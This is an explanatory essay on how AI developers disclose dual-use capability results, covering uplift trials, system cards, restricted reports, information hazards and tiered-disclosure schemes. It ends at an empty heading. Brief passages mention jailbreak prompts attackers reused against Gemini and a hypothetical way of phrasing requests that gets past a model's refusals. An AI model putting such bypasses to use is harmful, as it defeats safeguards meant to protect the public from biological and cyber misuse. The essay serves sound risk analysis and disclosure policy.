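# How AI developers disclose dual-use capability results: restricted reports, system cards and open papers

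## What a capability result contains and who can receive it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. A capability result is a finding about what a model can do, along with the method and evidence behind it. Most of the abilities tested are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, worked with a biosecurity start-up to have its GPT-5 model improve a protocol for molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria). Molecular cloning is routine in medical research, but it is also one of the steps in building a virus from scratch. A developer with such a result has to decide what to publish, what to share with chosen recipients and what to keep private. Developers disclose these results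 mainly through open papers, system cards and restricted reports.

In one such result, chatbots may have helped beginners a little with laboratory work but did not help more of them complete the core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use the strongest large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with low-risk materials in place of dangerous ones. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In cell culture, which means keeping human cells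 alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059, one-sided).

### The parts of a result

A full account of a dual-use capability result has up to nine parts: the research question, the threat model, the test method, example tasks, elicitation, scores, transcripts, interpretation and a decision on a capability threshold. Some of these would be of real use to an attacker, while others would barely help. Readers need several parts of each kind to judge the claim.

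A published capability result can help an attacker in two ways. It can create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives as examples detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon and little-known facts about particular pathogens. A result can also create an attention hazard, even without technical detail, by drawing notice to a harmful possibility that someone might otherwise have overlooked.

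The research question is nearly always safe to publish. In the trial it was whether LLMs make novices better at this kind of laboratory work. The threat model explains why the question matters by specifying who the attacker is, what they are trying to do, and what the AI model would have to contribute. Hong and colleagues had in mind a novice working without outside help, so they supplied no protocols and blocked email and messaging. Their results therefore provide little direct evidence on whether a model speeds up a team of trained virologists, which a reader who did not know the threat model could easily miss. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), a co-author of the trial who works there also stresses that the trial directly addressed only one threat model. Threat models become more hazardous to publish as they become more detailed. Anybody could write "a beginner tries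 to make a known virus", but a fully worked threat model that names the biological agent and gives the critical steps in order starts to look like a plan.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models (the most capable of their time), describes a few standard kinds of test in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with standard scoring, so testers can compare models. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and probe a model interactively for harmful abilities and weak safeguards. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, usually by assigning them to the two groups at random.

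The trial was an uplift study, but that label covers very different experiments. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience insert supplied DNA into bacteria and produce a peptide. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) involved no lab work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did coding tasks. "Novices with LLMs did better" would mean something different in each case. Readers can tell which meaning applies from a general description of the method, which gives an attacker very little.

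Example tasks show how hard a test is and how closely it resembles the real activity. Hong and colleagues published their success criteria. For cell culture, a participant had to carry the cells through three rounds of regrowth, with at least 85% of them alive in the last two. Publishing this was safe because the cells were ordinary laboratory stock. When a task concerns an actual weapon, the example itself may be hazardous, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend redaction. Their invented example asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen. They redact the pathogen's name, the trait and the laboratory steps, but a reader can still see that the test requires a long, specific procedure and that this question is of medium difficulty. But Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared public reports on three leading models from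 spring 2025 and found no example benchmark question in any of them.

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools, better instructions or further training. Without an account of it, a reader cannot tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or how it was used. The LLMs in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, and every participant had four hours of training in how to use such systems. But 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, which might have helped them troubleshoot an experiment. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their numbers as a worst-case estimate. Elicitation details are awkward to publish because a precise account of what made a model more capable also shows others how to do it.

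Scores alone usually do little harm, but they can mislead. Reed and colleagues give the example of the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark about troubleshooting laboratory work. In its report on o3, OpenAI gave that model and its predecessor, o1, the same score of 59% on a version where each question had one right answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to select every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 had not improved on o1.

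The cell-culture result is just as sensitive to the choice of method. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with LLMs and 62.5% without, a difference that *is* statistically significant (P = 0.025). The analysis of all 153 participants deserves more weight because it keeps the random assignment intact. Still, someone who received only one of the two comparisons would reach a different conclusion depending on which one it was.

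Transcripts are the record of what people typed and what the model answered. When the model's advice is good, they are probably the most useful part to an attacker, because they contain that advice step by step. They can also change what a result means. In the trial's molecular cloning task, 60 people in the LLM group requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct DNA, so poor bench technique looked like the main obstacle. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that many participants had requested several DNA fragments, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones at the bench. They counted only 29 people who had a combination of fragments and method that could have worked.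 The success rate at the hands-on step could then be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the earlier count.

That attributes some of the failure to the models' advice rather than the participants' manual skill, although nobody can know how the others would have done with the right fragments. Outsiders could not easily have made the correction, because Hong and colleagues list their pre-registration, analysis plan and code as public, but not the transcripts.

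Interpretation turns scores into a claim about the world, and people who agree on the scores can still disagree about what they mean. Hong and colleagues describe a modest benefit. The METR post treats the trial as a sign that current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. Rodriguez and colleagues are less reassured. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect that newer trials could find more uplift. Readers need this reasoning to argue with it. In a more dangerous setting it could need some redaction too, since an analysis of which step defeats most beginners also shows where they should get help.

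The last part exists only when a developer is making a decision about its own model. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, had no such decision to make. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A capability threshold in that framework is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The developer's decision may take up one line ("the model has not reached the threshold"), which is hard to assess unless the developer also states what evidence would have led to the opposite decision. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary benchmark on which a science undergraduate would score 60%. A model's score below that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, while anything higher calls for more testing. They want developers to set such ranges before the test.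 Reed and colleagues examined three reports, none of which specified concretely what would have proved its conclusions wrong.

### Who receives which parts

An open paper is a research article, preprint or dataset that anyone can read. A system card, also called a model card or model report, is a developer's public report on one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. A restricted report goes only to named recipients, such as a government body, another developer or an outside evaluator.

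| Form | Who can read it | Who writes it | Typical detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open paper | Anyone | Developers, universities, nonprofits, government institutes | One study in depth: method, analysis and scores, without the most hazardous specifics |
| System card | Anyone | The model's developer | Many tests of one model, each fairly brief, with the developer's conclusion about risk |
| Restricted report | Named recipients | A developer or an outside evaluator | Whatever the recipients need, which may include full threat models, elicitation methods and transcripts |

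Anyone can read a system card or an open paper, so the two differ mostly in who writes them and what they cover. A system card accompanies a product and covers whatever its developer tested. An open paper addresses a research question, and its writers may have no model of their own. A restricted report is different in kind because its writer knows who will read it and can choose the detail to suit them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides a single result in a similar way, assigning some parts to the public, some to trusted experts and some to almost nobody.

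The same result usually appears in more than one form. The Frontier Model Forum's list of public sources on biological safety tests includes research papers that document an evaluation in detail, as well as blog posts and model cards that may mention one without describing it in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for independent audits of AI companies, in which outsiders get a redacted or summarised version and the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full report.

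The laboratory trial has already been reported in several versions. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised the preprint, which includes the statistical models and the task criteria. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarises the same findings in plain language, with rounded percentages and far less detail on methods. It reports that the LLM group was ahead on 16 of 17 intermediate steps, while the preprint reports 21 of 22. Both results point in the same direction and the difference hardly matters here, but it is a small reason for caution about quoting whichever version is easiest to read. The METR post omits most of the numbers and draws lessons for policy. Later work on the transcripts brings the total to four accounts of one experiment, each with a different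 selection of its parts.

### Disclosing a result and releasing a model

Disclosing a result means telling somebody what a model can do, while releasing a model means letting people use it. Developers tend to publish system cards on launch day, so the two often happen together, but either can happen without the other.

Developers sometimes release models without disclosing capability results. When Reed and colleagues chose reports to compare, they noted that some companies had published no report for their flagship models, or had included too little about chemical and biological testing to support a comparison. An organisation can also publish a result without releasing a model. Active Site did this with a trial of other organisations' models, which had already been available for months. A developer can also describe the abilities of a model it keeps internal. There may be good reason to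 share that description with somebody, because a model can cause harm even if its developer never deploys it outside the company, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

A capability result published alongside a model release may not describe the released version. Developers often test a version without safeguards, or an earlier version than the one on sale, so McCaslin and colleagues ask them to specify which version they tested. The trial participants, for example, used unfiltered LLMs, so their results describe what the underlying models could contribute. An ordinary customer asking the same questions might have received a refusal.

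The two decisions also differ in how far a developer can undo them. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can tighten the safeguards if it later finds them too weak, and METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials depends on this. A developer has no such control over a public document once people have copied it, or over a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) it has published for anyone to download.

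## When publishing details raises or lowers the risk of misuse

Publication is hard to undo, so a developer has to judge its likely effect on misuse beforehand. Publication can help both people who want to cause harm and people trying to prevent it, and much of the disagreement about disclosure is over which group gains more.

### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate by distinguishing several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to create a hazard. An attention hazard can arise even when all the ideas and data are already public, because an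 attacker still has to search countless ways to do harm for an effective one, and public debate about society's worst weaknesses narrows that search.

A capability result can contain several kinds of information hazard. A transcript with working laboratory instructions is a data hazard, while an elicitation method is closer to an idea hazard. A high score on a virology test gives an attacker no instructions, but it suggests where to look for them.

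Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms, and he did not conclude that people should generally publish less. He also noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that clumsy ones backfire. *Spycatcher*, by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. But in his paper Bostrom catalogued the harms of information without trying to weigh them against the benefits.

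### What attackers and defenders gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose weighing what a publication would add to attackers' ability to cause harm against what it would add to defenders' ability to prevent it. They were writing for AI researchers, soon after OpenAI started an argument about publication by withholding the full version of its GPT-2 text generator.

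Publication adds little to the risk of misuse if attackers would discover the knowledge themselves or get it from each other anyway. Researchers sometimes also argue for publishing on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason to publish. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

To misuse a publication, attackers also have to find it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. The publication might contain everything they need, or they might still need money, equipment and years of practice. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since the design of a detection system may show them how to evade it.

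Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight is most useful to a strong research group that had narrowly missed it. Ready-made code helps weaker groups more, because experts could write their own from the paper. Something similar probably holds for capability results. A beginner could follow a step-by-step transcript, but only a team with engineers and a model they control could do much with an account of how to train a model for a dangerous task.

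Defenders, too, may already know what the publication would tell them. A warning adds nothing if there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, but if there are many hidden weaknesses, learning about a particular one can be very valuable. The benefit depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it would be to distribute. The owner of a website can fix its code for every visitor at once, while physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and he knew of no simple and complete remedy other than giving up master keys.

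A developer can respond to a capability result by tightening the safeguards on its own model, without publishing anything. Any added protection from publication comes from what others do with the information, including rival developers whose models may have the same ability, governments, vaccine researchers, and customers who might press a careless developer to do better. Publishing a detail that none of them can act on does little for defence.

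Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, on security grounds alone, publishing would do more harm than good for a significant fraction of AI research. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Their examples were mostly fake text and fake speech, so the conclusion does not automatically apply to tests of biological or cyber abilities. They also left out the non-security benefits of openness, including scientific progress and public control over science, so a result could be somewhat harmful on their measure and still be worth publishing.

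### Comparing added harm with added protection

All of these factors feed into one comparison:

change in misuse risk = added harm − added protection

As an invented example, suppose the risk of a serious attack aided by a certain kind of model is 1.0% a year. Publishing a result in full would help attackers enough to add 0.2 percentage points, but defenders who act on it would remove 0.3 points, so the yearly risk would fall to 0.9%. If no fix were available, publication would have no protective effect and the risk would rise to 1.2%.

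Developers are often unsure whether defenders will act. If the probability that they do is *p*, the expected change in risk is 0.2 − 0.3*p* points, so publication lowers the expected risk only if *p* is greater than two-thirds.

The developer can also change what it publishes. In the last row of the table, it removes the laboratory steps that would help attackers most, which makes the result slightly less useful to defenders.

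| Invented case | Added harm (points) | Added protection (points) | Yearly risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Full publication, defenders act | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9% |
| Full publication, no fix available | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Redacted publication, defenders act | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.8% |

The redacted version does best here because redaction removes much more of the harm than of the protection. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends the general aim of disclosing hazardous information in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage compared with good ones.

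Nobody can estimate the real quantities this precisely, and an attack's severity matters as well as its probability. An extra 0.1 points of risk is much worse if the attack is a pandemic than if it is password theft. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, and a good capability result provides such information.

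*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of novices doing written and coding tasks, defends publication in its impact statement, arguing that concealing the evidence would hold back governance, training and access controls. To limit harm, the researchers left out operational and instructional detail and reported aggregated results. This seems sensible, since a regulator can act on the size of an effect without seeing the answers that produced it.

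### Software flaws and human disease

Publishing a software flaw usually does more good than harm once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch (a correction to the code). Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that automatic updates can distribute it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers less protection.

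People can't be protected from a virus with an automatic update, the way software can be patched. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Even when a vaccine is feasible, scientists have to develop and test it, manufacturers have to produce it and health workers have to give it to people. Attackers could use a published method throughout that time. The case for publishing is stronger if an effective treatment could be ready reasonably soon.

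A dispute over mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice, shows how hard it can be to judge whether publication raises or lowers risk. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a genetically modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that a similar change could let smallpox escape its vaccine. Critics thought the information could only endanger people. Others thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues do not settle the dispute, but they suggest that publishing to raise the alarm may need a stronger justification because the worst case was a catastrophe for civilisation.

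Publishing details can help people defend against a biological threat even when there is no cure. In 2011, two laboratories found that H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people, could become contagious among mammals. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. Supporters of publication replied that people monitoring wild flu strains needed to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between deliberate and natural threats, since disclosing more helps someone who wants to start a pandemic, but disclosing less makes a natural one harder to foresee.

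The cyber case for openness also has limits. Many users are slow to install patches, so a flaw can remain useful to attackers after it becomes public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that government-backed groups used AI in late 2025 to research publicly known vulnerabilities. Moreover, if a model can find flaws in many programs, each maker can patch its own program, but no single patch removes the model's ability. Defenders then have to use similar models to find the flaws first. The comparison with ordinary software flaws therefore supports publishing the particular flaws a model discovers much more than it supports publishing the method that made the model good at finding them.

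### The arguments against secrecy

Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, users have to hide only the key, which they can easily change if it leaks. Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes that the designers missed. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a society has poor security if it relies on nobody learning how to make a certain pathogen.

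Publishing a dangerous method does not necessarily improve security. Kerckhoffs's rule that a system should stay secure even when its design is public was meant for people who could redesign their system, and nobody can redesign the human immune system to withstand a fully informed attacker. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) explains why the rule suits some problems better than others. Secrecy works poorly when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly with little effort, as they can with mass-market software, but works better against a first attack on a military base. AI misuse includes both situations. Someone with a chatbot account can try one prompt after another, so a developer should not expect a weakness in its safeguards to stay secret for long. Failed laboratory work takes time and money, so withholding a difficult step could delay an attacker much longer.

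Whether attackers would rediscover an unpublished result also depends on who they are. A well-funded state programme plausibly would, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to considering only the most capable actors, because many others have less talent and computing power. They add that far more people can reproduce a published idea than could have come up with it themselves. Lewis and colleagues argue that when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, sharing an easily discovered hazard widely may do little damage and could help defenders, but that when they are numerous and unskilled, many might never make even an easy discovery on their own. How long rediscovery would take also affects when to publish.

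*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) leaves out citations to some hazards that are already public, on the grounds that each new link makes dangerous technical details easier to find. This is a reasonable precaution for detailed instructions, but it would be a poor reason to hide the general finding that a model performs well on biology questions, which anyone with access to the model could check.

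The best-supported objection to secrecy is that it can keep information from more defenders than attackers. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin. Because existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise it, the journal agreed to let them withhold its genetic sequence. But this also limited the number of groups that could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories later received samples of the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin did work, so secrecy had prolonged a false alarm. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake about its own model, and the Frontier Model Forum accordingly counts replication and comparison by other researchers among the benefits of sharing more detail.

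Secrecy can also benefit the people who keep the secrets. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they unsurprisingly see publication as a danger. Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish, and outsiders may be unable to tell these from security reasons.

In the botulinum case, sharing samples with other laboratories was enough to correct the error. This selective sharing is easiest when the defenders who could help are few and known. Swire finds that public disclosure helps defenders more when they are numerous, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when no authority can put the defences in place. Private sharing therefore suits an elicitation method that only a few AI laboratories need, but not a general warning to every hospital or software maintainer.

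Warnings can themselves raise the risk of misuse, and al-Qaeda is a well-documented example. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote in a message about biological and chemical weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make such weapons from easily available materials. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* and suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who in 1997 held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington.

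The programme that followed was a failure. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The warnings may have given al-Qaeda the idea, but not the skill to carry it out. The case is therefore somewhat reassuring about general warnings, but less so about publishing a result which shows that a particular model can replace an expert, because al-Zawahiri had identified finding a specialist as the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward.

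Trying to suppress a hazardous finding late can increase the risk of misuse. Lewis and colleagues point out that a public dispute over whether to release a finding draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches experts consider dangerous. They recommend deciding how to handle hazardous findings before the research starts, where possible.

### Evidence from actual misuse

There is little direct evidence on whether published AI evaluations have led to misuse. The closest examples from 2025 and 2026 involve other published material, or misuse of the models themselves. In January 2025, Computer Weekly reported that Google's threat intelligence team had described a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get a model past its safeguards, on Google's Gemini model. One government-backed group had copied prompts from public sources,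 and the attempts failed. These cases show that attackers reuse published material about AI, but they can't paste a benchmark score into a chatbot and use it as they would a jailbreak prompt.

In 2026 Google announced that, for the first time, it had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed had been developed with AI. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's discovery may have prevented that. The case is evidence that attackers find capable models useful, but not that they learned this from a system card or a research paper.

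The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring. An attack rarely shows which public documents the attacker read. Al-Zawahiri's message became known because a journalist in Kabul bought two computers that the seller said had been stolen from an al-Qaeda commander's office. Developers also tend to withhold the details they consider most dangerous, so the record so far is weak evidence of what would happen if they published them.

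## Sorting a result into public, shared and private parts

A developer can publish most of a result and withhold the parts that would help an attacker, but it needs a way to decide which parts those are. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed one for tests of biological abilities. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. Tier 1 is public. Tier 2 is shared with trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. Tier 3 is private, usually limited to the developer and a few others who have to act on the information.

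The scheme reflects the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies, which are also the firms that would use it. It defaults to caution, so information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. Taken literally, that is stricter than weighing added harm against added protection, because even a small hazard would block publication, no matter how much it would help defenders. The tiers themselves are more permissive, with 11 of the 18 kinds of information in the public tier.

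### What goes in each tier

The public part of a report should state the research question so that other researchers know the study's scope, but not so precisely that it reveals a hazardous threat model. It should name the scientific field and may name a sub-field, such as virology. It should describe the method in general terms, for example as a controlled trial or a benchmark on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, so that outside experts can assess the findings. For a benchmark, it should include one example question with any hazardous detail removed. If people took part, it should give their expertise in biology and their experience with AI, since both affect how far the result applies.

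The public part of a report should name the models tested, so that others can repeat the work, and include example tasks, which make the result more concrete and help other evaluators design their own tests. It should explain the statistical analysis in enough detail for readers to criticise it. It should also give the main findings, including overall accuracy, how the human participants performed, and the level of risk before and after safeguards. If the test used a public benchmark, the report should give the methods and results in full, which adds little risk because anyone can already read the questions. It should state any limitations, such as low statistical power, so that readers don't misread the results.

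Trusted networks should receive the fully specified threat model, which experts need for technical discussion, except in most cases involving the most severe threats. They should also receive the in-depth methods, which may involve hazardous datasets or benchmarks that a company regards as its property. The brief says the detailed methods of some tests, such as uplift studies, should be shared only at this level or kept private. The 2026 novice laboratory trial published its task criteria, so it was arguably more open than the Forum recommends. A detailed interpretation of the results also belongs at this level, since experts can comment on it without the public learning which findings are most dangerous. Elicitation details belong here too, although experts disagree about those.

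Three kinds of information are private. Specific model vulnerabilities, such as a method for getting hazardous answers from a particular model, should go only to people who need them to make a decision, including the developer, the evaluator and national security bodies. The data used to train a model to do better on a biology benchmark should also stay private, because it could be misused and may be commercially valuable. A developer can still announce that it *excluded* some data, such as virology papers. Private test datasets may go to other evaluators who need them, and the brief allows sharing them through trusted networks in some cases.

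Under these tiers, a company does not have to say whether it is withholding something for commercial or security reasons. Labeling each omission with its reason would take a developer very little effort, and readers would then know which omissions to worry about.

### Items whose tier depends on the result

Eight of the 18 kinds of information have an asterisk because the right tier for them depends on what the test found. Four are in the public tier: the models tested, the example tasks, the analysis and the main findings. The four in other tiers are the threat model, the detailed interpretation, the elicitation details and the specific vulnerabilities. Footnotes add the sub-field and the participants, which a developer may decide to describe vaguely after seeing the results.

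The guidance on naming models is hard to apply. One passage recommends naming a model if the results would not significantly increase biological risk, or if the model is already publicly available, since outside security experts could then help with the problem. A later passage says not to disclose that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase the risk. These instructions conflict when a publicly available model has a serious weakness, which is surely when a developer most needs advice.

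A developer can share vulnerabilities more widely once it has fixed them, or after a preset time. The brief gives 12 months as an example. A deadline stops a developer from keeping a weakness secret indefinitely by not fixing it. But it works badly for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people will still be using copies of the flawed version after 12 months. The brief also sets no release date for threat models, detailed interpretations or elicitation methods, so these could stay restricted long after the reason for restricting them has gone.

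Two footnotes describe the experts' disagreement over elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish the details of their elicitation methods despite the risk of misuse, but there was too little agreement to put them in the public tier. The brief therefore suggests publishing something more abstract, such as the number of hours spent or the general approach (for instance, giving the model tools).

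If a developer reports spending only ten hours on elicitation, readers have good reason to doubt a finding that the model can't do something, but even a report of 1,000 hours doesn't tell them whether the developer tried the right things. The case for publishing more about the method is probably strongest when the model performed badly, because readers then most need to know how hard the testers tried, and a method that failed to produce a dangerous ability is less useful to an attacker. It could still help an attacker, though, because it might work on next year's model.

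### One uplift study with two outcomes

Suppose a developer gives 120 novices a set of written laboratory-planning tasks involving harmless bacteria. Half can use its new model, and half can use only the internet. The developer spends 200 hours on elicitation beforehand. Without the model, 18 of 60 people succeed (30%).

In one version of the story, 19 of the 60 people with the model succeed (32%), and the developer concludes that the model has not reached the capability threshold. In the other version, 39 of 60 succeed (65%), and the developer concludes that the model has crossed it. Testers in that version also find a way to phrase requests that gets past the model's refusals. The tiers would sort these results roughly as follows.

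| Part of the result | No effect found | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Question, general method and participants | Public | Public, perhaps without the sub-field |
| Name of the model | Public | Public, but with no mention of the way past its refusals |
| Example task | Public | Trusted networks, if it shows where the model helped |
| Success rates | Public | Trusted networks; the public learns the overall risk level |
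| Analysis of each task | Largely public | Trusted networks |
| Full threat model | Trusted networks | Trusted networks, or private if the threat is very severe |
| Elicitation | Hours and general approach public, possibly more | Trusted networks, perhaps with the hours public |
| Way past the refusals | None found | Private until fixed, or for a preset time |

The differences between the columns come mostly from one paragraph of the brief. It reports that some experts want more transparency in all areas when a developer makes an "inability safety claim", meaning a claim that a model lacks a certain ability. They argue that there is less to hide because the evaluator has checked for the dangerous ability and not found it, and that outsiders need the details to review the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and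 publish only something like the overall risk level.

The invented study shows why the details matter for a claim of inability. With only 60 people in each group, a difference of two percentage points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −15 to +18 points. Readers need the counts, not just the sentence "we found no uplift", to work this out and object that the study could easily have missed a substantial effect.

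When the threshold has been crossed, the public has to trust the developer's conclusion. The developer may have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since a claim that a model is dangerous also implies that it is capable, which might impress customers and investors. Testers can also overestimate or underestimate the danger by honest mistake. Outsiders would find a false alarm hard to correct, as they did with the botulinum toxin.

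### What readers can infer from missing detail

If developers publish more when a result is reassuring, readers can infer something when developers publish less. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold, and that developers withhold the details for 90% of models that have crossed it and 20% of those that haven't, perhaps for commercial reasons. If the report then omits the details, the reader's estimate should rise to about 53%.

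Out of 100 such models, 20 have crossed the threshold and 80 have not. The developers withhold the details for 18 of the 20 and for 16 of the 80, or 34 models in all. The probability that a model has crossed the threshold, given that its developer withheld the details, is therefore

P(crossed | withheld) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 53%.

The reader's estimate rises from 20% to 53% even though the developer has said nothing about the result. When a developer publishes the details, the estimate falls to about 3% (2 of the remaining 66 models).

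The omission reveals less if developers often withhold details for other reasons. If they did so for 70% of the models that had not crossed the threshold, the estimated chance that a model with omitted details had crossed it would be only 24%. Developers who routinely withhold details can therefore hide dangerous results better than those who rarely do. This is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be open by default, because people are likely to notice when a company that normally publishes a great deal leaves something out.

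Missing details give away less if the developer has already announced that the model crossed the threshold, as the Forum's suggestion of publishing the overall risk level would allow. But if the developer named the sub-field in every previous report and this time writes only "biology", an attacker might still guess that the model is most helpful in the usual sub-field. This clue is weak and far less useful than a working protocol, but it is the kind of attention hazard that the omission was meant to prevent.

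Making openness depend on the result is also somewhat circular. Outsiders need the details to check the developer's conclusion, but that conclusion determines whether they get the details. If the developer wrongly concludes that a model is safe, it will publish the details, which gives others a chance to find the mistake but may also accidentally release something hazardous.

### Fixing the level of detail before the test

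A developer can prevent the inference by deciding what to publish before it knows the result, and then keeping to that decision. An omission is then equally likely whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so the reader's estimate stays at 20%.

In the example with 100 models, developers that always withheld the details would hold back 64 harmless reports that they would otherwise have published, while those that always published the details would expose 18 dangerous results that they would otherwise have withheld. Neither policy seems attractive, particularly when one dangerous result might do more harm than dozens of harmless reports do good.

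As a compromise, the developer could set a minimum of public detail that is safe to publish whatever the result. This could include the research question, the general method, the number and background of the participants, the hours spent on elicitation and the threshold decision. Everything else would go to the same trusted recipients every time. The developer would have to avoid publishing extra detail after a reassuring result, because its absence from a later report could hint at a worrying one. The public would then lose the extra detail that some of the Forum's experts want for claims that a model lacks a capability, and would have to rely on the trusted recipients to check those claims.

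A developer also cannot foresee every finding. It might promise to publish an example task and then discover that the model's answer contained something new and dangerous. It would need an exception for such cases, and if it used the exception, readers would again learn that something had happened.

Publishing the threshold decision every time seems the most valuable part of this compromise, because that decision is the main thing readers would otherwise try to guess. It does create some attention hazard whenever a model crosses the threshold. Developers could then vary the details somewhat depending on the result, without leaving readers to wonder whether the model was dangerous.

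### What companies have promised

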